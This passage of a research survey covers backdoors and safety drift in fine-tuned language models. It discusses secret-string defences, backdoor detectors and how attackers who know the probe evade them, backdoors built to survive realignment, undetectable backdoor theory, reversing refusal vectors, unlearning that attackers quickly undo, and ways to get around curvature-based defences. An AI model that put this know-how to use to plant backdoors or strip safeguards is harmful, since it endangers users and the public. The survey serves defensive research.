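The string matters, but only when the model has trained with it. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, BackdoorAlign lowered the rate to 14.9%, compared with 60.0% for the same safety examples without the string.

Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10^676 different strings, so nobody will guess the secret one. Wang and colleagues chose random tokens partly because a customer might guess a readable prompt and then train the model to ignore it. Their main experiments show that the string works, but they don't include that attack, so they don't measure how much keeping the string secret helps.

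An attacker can also weaken BackdoorAlign without knowing the secret string. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) retested it in *SafeGrad* on a small Gemma model and raised the share of harmful examples in the customer's data from 5% to 25%. Unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 22.5%, still far below the 53.8% of an undefended model. With their own method, which removes the part of each training update that opposes safety and needs no secret, unsafe answers stayed at 4.2%. They had an incentive to tune their own method best, but the result suggests that a good secret string does not make up for a weak defence.

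The backdoor detector BEAT can fail if attackers learn its probe, a harmful question that the model normally refuses. BEAT joins the probe to each incoming request and checks whether the refusal disappears. *Probe before You Talk* (2025), which introduced BEAT, measures detection by the chance that a request with a trigger looks more suspicious than one without, which would be 50% for random guessing. BEAT scored 99.8% against an ordinary backdoor, but 42.6% when the attacker knew the probe and trained the model to keep refusing it.

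The paper calls this attack unrealistic because a defender can treat the probe as a key and keep changing it. Changing the probe would probably stop an attacker who had prepared for only one. It would do less against the backdoor that Zhang and colleagues designed to survive repair, which BEAT's usual settings missed completely, because that backdoor's hidden behaviour starts out looking like a refusal and should do so whichever probe the defender picks.

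### A game with two repairs

A defender could also use the choice of repair as the secret key, drawing the repair at random after the attacker has committed to an attack. Suppose there are two repairs, and each stops a different one of two attacks. Drawing at random then helps because the attacker can't know in advance which repair they will face, but it doesn't help against a third attack that survives both repairs.

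| | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Fair draw between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | Stopped | Succeeds | Succeeds half the time |
| Attack B | Succeeds | Stopped | Succeeds half the time |
| Attack C | Succeeds | Succeeds | Always succeeds |

We first leave out attack C. Attack B always beats repair 1 and attack A always beats repair 2, so an attacker who knows which repair the defender will use always wins. If the defender instead uses repair 1 with probability q and repair 2 otherwise, attack A succeeds with probability 1 − q and attack B with probability q. The attacker picks the attack more likely to succeed, so the defender does best by setting q to one half. This holds the attacker to a 50% chance of success even if the attacker knows q, as long as the defender draws the repair after the attacker has chosen an attack.

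Attack C ruins this. An attacker who has it can ignore the draw, and no choice of q makes any difference.

Game theorists had already made a general case for choosing defences at random. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that, in its model of image classification, some random mixture beats any single fixed classifier in the worst case. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) extends the analysis to attackers who also randomise. These results show that a good mixture exists, but they leave defenders far from having one.

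Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a mixture of two classifiers helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can fool each classifier. Let ρ be the share on which the attacker can fool either one, but never both with the same change. A fair draw then has a failure rate of

(η₁ + η₂ − ρ) / 2

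and it beats the better classifier only if ρ > |η₁ − η₂|. In the game without attack C, all three numbers are 1, so the formula gives one half. With attack C, ρ is 0 and the formula gives 1.

For a less extreme case, suppose the attacker can fool the first classifier on 60% of inputs and the second on 50%. If ρ is 30%, a fair draw fails on 40% of inputs, which is better than either classifier alone. If ρ is only 5%, the draw fails on 52.5%, and the defender should use the second classifier alone. Mixing two classifiers can't bring the failure rate below half that of the weaker one. Dbouk and Shanbhag add that a large ρ is hard to achieve in practice, because an attack on one classifier often works on another.

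Some safety repairs fail in different ways. In Zhang and colleagues' backdoor tests on Qwen3.5-9B, realignment left an ordinary backdoor working 1.4% of the time and an older persistent one 97.1% of the time. BEEAR left the ordinary backdoor working 58.7% of the time and the persistent one 7.7%. A defender who used realignment in 35% of cases and BEEAR in the rest would hold each backdoor's success rate to about 39%. The best split is uneven because each repair works partially and the attacker has to choose one backdoor for every request.

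But pruning alone held both backdoors to 21.6% or less, so a defender who had tested all the repairs would have had little reason to choose randomly between those two. The backdoor designed to survive repair was in effect attack C. On Llama-3.1-8B it survived standard realignment, BEEAR, CROW and pruning almost intact, so choosing randomly among the four would have achieved very little.

### Free retries

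The 50% in the game assumes a single attempt. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who submits the same input repeatedly. If a random defence holds with probability p on each try, it holds on all N tries with probability p^N, so a defence that stops 90% of attempts will probably fail within seven tries.

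Lucas and colleagues recommend making the random choices once and keeping them, so that repeating a failed attack doesn't help. They compared fixed and fresh random choices on randomised smoothing, an image defence that classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. The version with fixed choices was more robust against a repeated attack in every setting they tried.

But a fixed draw doesn't help if the attacker can change the attack. In the game without attack C, an attacker who fails with attack A knows that the defender is using repair 1 and can switch to attack B. The table gives the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

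| Attempts | New draw each time | One fixed draw, same attack | One fixed draw, attacker switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| 5 | 97% | 50% | 100% |

Choosing a repair at random, by whatever method, helps only when the available repairs fail in different ways and something limits how often the attacker can try again.

Having many possible draws may not help much more than having a few. Lucas and colleagues also tested DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then cleans it. Under attack, it kept 67% accuracy with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% with fresh noise each time. Three patterns did as well as fresh noise.

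### Who can use a private choice

A provider that fine-tunes and hosts a customer's model is in the best position to keep its choice of repair private, because it receives the data first, draws a repair afterwards and never hands over the weights. It can also make retries harder by charging for failed jobs, limiting resubmissions or checking who its customers are. Microsoft names the categories in which a model failed and doesn't charge for the run. This helps honest customers, but it also makes each retry cheaper and more informative for an attacker.

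Someone who downloads a publisher's model can also draw a repair at random in private, and the publisher may never learn the result. This protects an individual better than it protects the public. If 1,000 people download a model prepared with attack A and each makes a fair draw, about 500 of them end up with a harmful model. The draw hinders a publisher trying to reach one particular company, but it doesn't stop one who would accept any 500 victims.

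The draws also have to be unpredictable in practice. Seth and colleagues include a guide in SafeTune that suggests a kind of repair and a default method based on what users have access to, such as the training data or a reference model. This is good advice for repairing ordinary drift, but if most users follow it, an attacker can follow it too and prepare for the default.

Secret random choices do little to protect weights that are already public. The choices were made before anyone downloaded the weights, and their result is fixed in the file. Anyone with the file can make as many attempts as they like on their own computer, without being noticed, and can tailor each one to those particular weights.

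A secret string works no better, because BackdoorAlign protects a model only while the provider adds the string, and anyone who holds the weights can leave it out. Omitting it raised the attack success rate from 3.6% to 26.2% in Wang and colleagues' test. The string may also not stay secret. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a statistic that can identify one of the words or word fragments in a backdoor's trigger from the weights, without running the model.

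Khilar also found that training a model to defeat the statistic can reduce the statistic's success to zero, though traces of the trigger remained in all eight models trained this way. A provider could perhaps use the same method to hide a safety string, but would gain little, since an attacker with the weights can omit the string without finding it.

### The case for publishing

If a repair's security depends on a small secret, publishing the rest should do little harm, and it lets outsiders test whether the repair works. For example, the original tests of the randomised defence proposed in *Randomization matters* showed a gain of about 15 percentage points over adversarial training, against an attack that already took the randomness into account. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, then used a stronger attack and found the defence less robust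 than a single adversarially trained model.

The original attack averaged over the defence's two classifiers, which is the standard way to deal with randomness. This can fail when one change to an image fools the first classifier and a different change fools the second, because the average can point to a third change that fools neither. Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack instead worked through the classifiers one at a time. Their later theorem helps explain why the defence was weak. An attacker could fool one of its two classifiers on every input, so there was little to gain from choosing between them at random.

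The designers had tested their defence in good faith with an adaptive attack, and the mistake was subtle. Without publication, an attacker might well have been the only one to notice it. Outside tests have also exposed weaker claims about fine-tuning defences. In SafeTune's comparisons, seven published methods for protecting a model during fine-tuning did barely better than no protection, although Seth and colleagues used their own implementations and ran each test once.

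Publication also lets people reuse repairs. Seth and colleagues point out that the developer who fine-tuned a drifted model is usually best placed to repair it. Many such developers have no safety researchers, but they can apply a published repair in seconds or minutes. If every company kept its repairs private, these developers would have to invent their own or go without, and customers would have no good way to tell a sound repair from a worthless one.

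Randomness makes outside testing harder, which is one of Lucas and colleagues' main objections to it. An evaluator who sees a random defence survive an attack can't easily tell whether the defence is strong or noise disrupted the attack. A developer who chooses a repair by private random draw can reduce this problem by letting evaluators fix the draw and test every possible repair separately.

### The case for holding parts back

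Knowing the repair method can help an attacker a great deal, as Lee and colleagues' informed attack showed. Withholding the method forces an attacker to rediscover it or to experiment without knowing what the defender will do. This gives the defender time, which is useful if spent testing the repair or preparing an alternative.

Withholding a simple method probably delays attackers only briefly. Adding a safety vector, for example, is one line of arithmetic, and someone who knows the field could guess that a defender might try it. Withholding also works only until the method leaks, because nobody can make it secret again.

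Some repairs also pose a more direct danger because people can run them in reverse. RESTA adds a safety vector to restore refusal, and subtracting the same vector weakens refusal. Seth and colleagues acknowledge that people could use unlearning and weight arithmetic this way. SafeTune's introductory example removes refusal from a small Qwen model to show that the library has correctly identified the refusal direction. The model refused all four harmful test requests before the change and none afterwards. Seth and colleagues call this a diagnostic demonstration and left the harmful answers out of their paper.

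Abliteration and cheap fine-tuning on harmful examples were public long before SafeTune, so a library mainly makes such reversals more convenient. The case for withholding is stronger for anything that would save an attacker work that is still difficult, such as a tested attack on a widely used repair or a model already prepared to survive such a repair.

A developer can also measure whether a secret is worth keeping by running the same attack with and without knowledge of it. For BEAT, knowledge of the probe lowered detection by 57 points, so a defender should hide the probe. For one-example realignment, training against the exact example made almost no difference, so publishing it added little risk.

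### SafeTune's licence and other release choices

SafeTune is a compromise between publishing everything and holding parts back. Lexsi Labs, which makes it, lets anyone read the code and use it free of charge for research, evaluation, education and audit. The Lexsi Source Available License forbids commercial exploitation and any use that degrades the safety of deployed models. Seth and colleagues deliberately chose terms that don't meet the usual definition of open source, because they see the restrictions as the way to limit misuse.

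They also release the library and its tests first, followed by the drifted adapters and aligned reference models in stages. They publish the drifted models because researchers need the same damaged models to compare repairs fairly. They release no harmful training data and publish refusal rates from their safety tests instead of the models' answers.

The licence gives Lexsi Labs legal grounds to object if a company misuses the library, and it may deter firms that care about their reputation. It will not stop an anonymous attacker, who can install SafeTune from PyPI, the public index of Python software, or read the papers behind the methods and write new code. A business that wants to repair its own product may need a separate commercial licence, which adds a cost for some of the developers the library is meant to help.

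Staged release has a firmer basis, since nobody can use a model that isn't available yet. But keeping the drifted models secret for long would give little protection, because Seth and colleagues made them with one pass of ordinary training on harmless data, and an attacker could make something similar, or worse, in an afternoon. Delaying their release mainly gives the developers time to check them.

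Other researchers have been more open. Zhang and colleagues released the code for one-example realignment and printed the example and training settings. They left defences against adaptive attackers to future work. Khilar published the code behind every result, including the attack that defeats the detector. Dbouk and Shanbhag released the attack that broke the earlier randomised defence and the improved defence they built afterwards.

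Wang and colleagues printed the secret string from their BackdoorAlign experiments. This does not harm providers who adopt the method, because they can quickly generate a new string.

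## Repairs with guarantees and what they cost

One repair leaves an attacker nothing to exploit. The defender deletes the fine-tuned model and goes back to the trusted model it came from. To see why other repairs are weaker, let θ_a be the aligned model before fine-tuning and Δ the change that fine-tuning made. A repair of the weights turns θ_a + Δ into

θ_a + T(Δ)

where T(Δ) is the change that remains after the repair. Rollback sets T(Δ) to zero. The attacker's choice of Δ then has no effect on the result, so there is nothing to gain from reading the repair paper.

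Rollback makes a model only as safe as the original, θ_a. If θ_a already answered many harmful requests, as Ministral-8B did, the restored model will too. The defender also has to get θ_a from someone other than the publisher of the suspect model. The main drawback is that rollback discards everything the fine-tuning was meant to add.

### What other repairs keep

Other repairs keep some or all of Δ because it also encodes the customer's task. RESTA keeps all of Δ and adds a fixed vector. Safe LoRA keeps a projection of the change in some layers and the whole change in the rest. IRR keeps every change that its test doesn't mark as unsafe.

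An attacker can reach any model that θ_a + T(Δ) can produce. To guarantee safety, the defender would have to prove that all of those models are safe, and none of the repairs described earlier comes with such a proof. Suppose a defender shrinks every change to a tenth of its size, so that T(Δ) = 0.1Δ. An honest customer loses most of the customisation, but an attacker who expects the shrinking can submit a change ten times as large, which the repair will reduce to the change the attacker wanted. The oversized version may work badly before the repair, which could reveal the attack, but the shrinking does not prevent it.

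A defender can get a guarantee by limiting the possible resulting models to a set small enough to check. For example, a company could test 1,000 adapters in advance and replace each customer's adapter with the most similar of these. An attacker could then choose only among models the company had already tested, but customers would get very little customization.

### Retraining from trusted weights

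Between these extremes, the defender can discard the untrusted weights, screen the fine-tuning data, and train the trusted model on what remains. Even an attacker who published the original model and could set every weight can then influence the result only through the data, as an uploader can.

The defender should also add a safety constraint, as SafeTune's constrained retraining does, because clean data can cause drift too. All this requires the original data and takes hours, according to Seth and colleagues, while patching a finished model takes seconds. Screening can still miss an attack whose examples each look harmless alone.

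Even so, taking the weights out of the attacker's hands rules out some of the worst backdoors, as Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves. Suppose an attacker wants a backdoor whose trigger rule V is like a cryptographic lock. The attacker can easily make new triggers, but nobody else can work out the rule, even with many examples. If the attacker can only poison the labels of training data, this is impossible. Let S be the poisoned data and B a test of whether the backdoor fires. Then

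h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is itself a way of learning V from examples. If training on S installs the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover it. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn, the model can't learn it either.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a simple secret rule, the attacked models correctly distinguished triggers from other inputs 86–94% of the time, and a defender trained on the same number of examples did so 85–93% of the time. With a rule designed to be hard to learn, both were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

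The theorem assumes the defender has representative, correctly labelled examples of triggers, but most defenders have none. In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing search method to find likely triggers from the model alone. This worked well for simple rules, but for the most complex rule most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The theorem also covers only recovering the trigger rule, not removing the backdoor. It doesn't apply to an attacker who sets the weights directly or designs the training inputs around a secret key.

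### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The defender must also trust whoever does the retraining. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies a client who pays a dishonest company to train a classifier. In its example, a bank buys a model that approves loans, and the company secretly sells applicants a tiny change to their application that guarantees approval.

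Suppose that a classifier answers either +1 or −1. The dishonest company produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key. With the key, it can turn any input x into a nearby input x′ such that

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier h̃ from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Goldwasser and colleagues define black-box undetectability, against a tester who can only try inputs, and white-box undetectability, against one who can also read every weight.

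"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that an attacker can use digital signatures to plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any classifier. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, as most of cryptography does. The white-box result covers only certain networks with one hidden layer of random features, and it assumes that specific mathematical problems are hard, including the lattice problems behind newer encryption standards.

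In the white-box construction, the company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A client could demand a cryptographic proof that the company had followed every step and still receive a backdoored model. To prevent this, the client has to supply the random numbers or get proof that they are genuinely random. Producing such proofs takes much more work than the training.

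Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can make any network immune to gradient descent, the method behind ordinary fine-tuning. The attacker rewrites the network, adding one layer and modestly increasing its size, so that it gives the same answers but has a gradient of zero for every loss. Gradient descent then can't change it, but a defender trying to realign the network would notice that training had no effect. The paper leaves open whether this construction can be combined with white-box undetectability.

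One suggested defence, randomised smoothing, averages a classifier's answers over noisy copies of each input. This blocks any trigger that changes the input by much less than the noise does. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can prepare a trigger that changes the input more. The defender can then add more noise, but this makes the classifier less accurate.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the lattice-based version of these backdoors, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The backdoor's owner therefore has no real advantage, even though the backdoor is well hidden.

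Their own construction gives the backdoor key's owner a provable advantage and hides the backdoor even from a tester with unlimited computing power. It works in deep networks whose first layer is random, stays frozen during training, and compresses n input values to m. The chance of telling a backdoored network from one without a backdoor is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If n is 10,000 times m, this limit is about 1%. The key lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same, which could help someone get a harmful file past a filter.

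Language models don't have a frozen random first layer of this kind. An earlier construction from 2024 extends to language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe it as far from practical. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs was the original. Even its honest models would have to contain obfuscated circuits.

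No one has proved that an attacker could hide an undetectable backdoor in an ordinary language model today. But the results rule out a general test that detects backdoors in every kind of model, so a defender who repairs only the models that fail a test may leave some backdoors in place.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare how a defender might remove an undetectable backdoor to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see.

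Their simplest example is a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, where results wrap around after n − 1. Suppose that n is 100 and an attacker has planted a backdoor that makes P give a wrong answer to 7 + 5. To compute 7 + 5 without knowing whether P has a backdoor, the defender picks a random number u, asks P for 7 + u and 5 − u, and then asks P to add the two results. With u = 40, the results are 47 and 65, which add up to 112, or 12 modulo 100. The backdoor affects the result for only two of the 100 possible values of u, so repeating this with a few random values of u and taking the most common answer almost certainly gives the correct answer, 12.

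To state this in general, let D be the true distribution of inputs and correct answers. The defender receives a suspect model f whose error on D is at most ε₀ and produces a new model g. The method is secure if, for every such f, however the attacker chose it,

distance(distribution of g, G_D) ≤ a negligible amount

and g almost always has an error of at most ε₁. Here G_D is a distribution of clean models that depends on the task and not on f.

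This comes close to having the advantages of rollback without the loss of utility. The result hardly depends on which accurate model the attacker supplied, but it can still be useful because the defender keeps what all accurate models of the task have in common. The defender can easily check that f is accurate enough and doesn't have to trust anything else about it.

However, Goldwasser and colleagues must assume that the correct answers follow a simple pattern. They prove results for three kinds of task:

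- **Yes-or-no functions with a few strong components.** These include shallow decision trees. The defender recovers the components from f, then estimates their sizes again from trusted data. For trees whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, this is faster than any known way of learning the function from scratch.
- **Nearly linear functions.** To get the answer for one input, the defender queries f at two random points on a line through that input and extends the line. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number n of input variables, but the error can grow in proportion to n. With 1,000 variables, f must be accurate to within 1/20,000 on most inputs to guarantee answers accurate to within 1. If the noise in the true answers is harmless, a better method reduces the growth factor to about n^(9/10), or roughly 500 in this case.
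- **Polynomials.** The same idea works with more points, but the error grows very quickly with the degree of the polynomial.

Nobody has found a comparable pattern in language. To answer a harmful request safely, the defender would have to break it into random-looking requests whose answers determine whether the model should refuse, and there's no obvious way to do this. The guarantee also concerns average accuracy. If harmful requests made up one in a million inputs, a model that answered all of them could still be 99.9999% accurate, and so could the clean models in G_D. A defender would have to define the task so that refusals counted for much more.

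### Catching the trigger in use

A defender who can't remove a backdoor may still be able to detect its use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues analyse this as a four-step game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024).

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an honest classifier f from some class F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored classifier f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
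4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with x*, and has to tell which.

If computing power is unlimited, the best chance of success that the defender can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d · ε))

where d is the VC dimension of F and Θ hides a constant factor. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which the classifiers in F can give every possible combination of answers, so it measures how flexible the class is. If d is 1,000, the constant is 1 and ε is one in a million, the defender fails about 0.1% of the time. If ε is one in a thousand, the defender can guarantee nothing better than a coin flip.

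The defender labels a small random sample of inputs with the suspect model's own answers, uses the sample to predict the answer to a new input, and compares the prediction with the model's actual answer. Because the backdoor affects so few inputs, a small sample will probably contain none of them, and the prediction will match the answer of a classifier without the backdoor. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a vote.

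A language model with 8 billion weights could easily have a VC dimension in the billions, so the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one in a billion inputs. This is a worst case over the whole class, and a defender might do much better against a particular model.

Limited computing power makes the defender's problem harder. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. This second result is probably a better guide to what a large network can hide. For decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs, however, defence is easier than learning and takes no longer than running the tree once.

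The game also depends on the trigger being chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, the honest and backdoored classifiers could be mirror images of each other, with no way to tell which was which. But a publisher who plants a backdoor in a real model can choose any trigger. The game doesn't cover a model that has become willing to answer harmful requests either, because that difference is not rare.

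### Whether a locked capability stays locked

These theorems treat the harmful behaviour as an error that the defender wants to correct. In a language model, the knowledge behind a harmful answer usually survives a repair, which only makes the model refuse to use it. Kuo and colleagues concluded from their editing attacks that lasting protection would require removing that knowledge. The conjecture is that anyone who holds the weights can restore a capability that a repair has only suppressed. This is consistent with the finding by Zloczower and colleagues that continued training made the model more harmful in all 72 of their runs against defended models.

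Taken literally, the conjecture is too strong. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that writes cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights, so that nobody can bring out the hidden behaviour without the key, even with full access to the weights. A developer could in principle lock dangerous knowledge the same way. But the model couldn't use that knowledge for ordinary tasks either, so for everyone without the key, locking it would be much the same as removing it.

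A more plausible version concerns capabilities that the model still uses. A model that can explain how vaccines work needs some of the biology that would also help someone make a pathogen, and refusal training leaves that biology easy to reach. If this version is right, the defender must accept either protection that an attacker can remove or a real loss of ability in the model.

The conjecture matters most when attackers have the weights. A provider that keeps the weights on its own servers may need only a good safeguard, because attackers can't tamper with it directly.

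### How quickly models relearn

Unlearning is a good test because it is supposed to remove knowledge, though Seth and colleagues warn that the usual methods may only suppress it. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly ten defended models could relearn. They used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge that could help someone make weapons. Guessing scores 25%. They trained each model at up to five learning rates and counted the steps until it scored above 60%. The table gives averages for the two highest rates.

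| Model | Score before the attack | Steps, second-highest rate | Steps, highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 48.2% | 20 | 10 |
| ELM (unlearning) | 20.4% | 23 | 20 |
| RMU (unlearning) | 25.9% | 30 | 23 |
| NPO (unlearning) | 28.2% | 40 | 46 |
| RepNoise (hardening) | 32.5% | 30 | 33 |
| TAR (hardening) | 29.0% | 66 | 66 |
| *Deep Ignorance* (filtered data) | 40.8% | not reached in 510 | 126 |

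After ELM, the model scored worse than guessing, but about 20 training steps brought it above 60%. The model is unlikely to have learned that much biology from scratch in so few steps. Most of the knowledge was probably still there, and the training made it accessible again. Some of the gain may instead have come from learning how to do this kind of test.

The choice of learning rate could easily have hidden this. At the lowest rate, TAR scored only 30.7% after 510 steps, which looks like excellent resistance, but at the second-highest it passed 60% in 66 steps. An attacker can try a few learning rates without knowing anything about TAR.

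The last model in the table comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, who filtered dangerous material out of the pretraining data. Before the attack, it had the highest score of the defended models in the table and so looked the least safe, but it took the longest to break. At the highest learning rate, the attack needed about twice as many steps as for TAR and six times as many as for ELM. Missing knowledge took longer to restore than suppressed knowledge, which supports the conjecture. The result also shows that a low score right after unlearning is a poor predictor of how long the effect will last.

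Still, 126 steps is a short attack. The filtered model scored well above chance from the start, so it either had kept some relevant knowledge or could infer some of the answers. The comparison is also rough because filtering requires training a model from scratch, while the other defences started from Llama, and different models respond differently to the same learning rate.

Filtering has drawbacks that these step counts don't measure. Only a developer who is about to pretrain a model can use it, so it can't repair a model that someone has already fine-tuned. Honest biologists can't get the filtered knowledge from the model either. An attacker who already has the dangerous material could put it in the prompt. Much harmful behaviour, such as writing a convincing scam email, uses ordinary skills that no developer would want to filter out.

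### Limits on slowing an attacker down

If a defender can't remove a capability, slowing the attacker may be the next best thing. Rosati and colleagues looked for the limits of this approach in the theory of optimisation. For a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, the best standard gradient method is sure to come within ε of the minimum after about

√(2L · r² / ε)

steps. Here r is the distance from the starting weights to the attacker's goal, and L is the maximum curvature, which measures how sharply the slope of the loss can change. To make the attack twice as long, a defender has to double the distance or quadruple the curvature. The loss of a real network isn't bowl-shaped, but greater curvature generally forces an attacker to take smaller steps there too.

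The SpecDef method raises the curvature without changing what the model does. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by two weights, 2 and 3. Changing the second weight by 0.001 changes the overall factor of 6 by 0.002. If the weights are instead 2,000 and 0.003, the factor is still 6, but the same change in the second weight moves it by 2. Training steps that used to be safe now wreck the model, and much smaller steps may be too small for the computer's arithmetic to register. SpecDef scales up some directions in selected layers of a network and adds layers that cancel the effect.

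Applying SpecDef to ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took less than 15 seconds. A Llama model's scores on standard benchmarks changed by at most about one point, even with a multiplier of a billion. With a multiplier of 10,000, every attempt to make an unlearned Llama model relearn biology broke the model within a few steps.

A defender who cautiously sets SpecDef's multiplier too low could make the attack faster. When Rosati and colleagues trained a Llama model on harmful answers at their lowest learning rate, it became harmful after 293 steps without SpecDef. With a multiplier of 1,000, it took an average of 33 steps, though at least one of the three runs broke the model. SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, so it suits only a model that nobody needs to adapt.

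An attacker who understands the method can get around it by spreading each enlarged matrix over several added layers, so that no single matrix is very large. Rosati and colleagues prove that if the network has n layers and M is the largest amount by which any of its weight matrices can stretch an input, then adding at most (k − 1) · n layers reduces that maximum to M^(1/k). With M at one million, two extra layers for each original one reduce it to 100. This removes most of the effect of the defender's multiplier, and the computation the attacker needs grows in proportion to the number of added layers.

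They tested this on a model with 360 million parameters. Undoing a multiplier of 100,000 required a model about four times as large, and undoing one of 10 million required a model about ten times as large. Making the multiplier 100 times larger made the attacker's model only about two and a half times larger. With the larger multiplier, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. These increases would deter a casual user but not anyone with a modest budget.

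The proof covers feedforward networks with well-behaved activation functions and bounded inputs, and Rosati and colleagues extend it to other common designs under further technical assumptions. They conclude that defences that work by slowing training cannot offer real security against a skilled attacker. Their analysis excludes attackers with the resources to train a model from scratch or copy the model's abilities into another one. They suggest looking at hardware controls and encryption instead.

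Rosati and colleagues' conclusion is slightly broader than the theorem. Adding layers undoes extra curvature, but it doesn't shorten the distance to the attacker's goal. They leave distance out because a pretrained model usually starts close to whatever someone wants to teach it, and because earlier attempts to increase the distance failed. Filtering the pretraining data may be an exception, since a model trained without text on a subject starts farther away. The theorem puts no upper limit on how much training an attacker would need to teach that model the subject.
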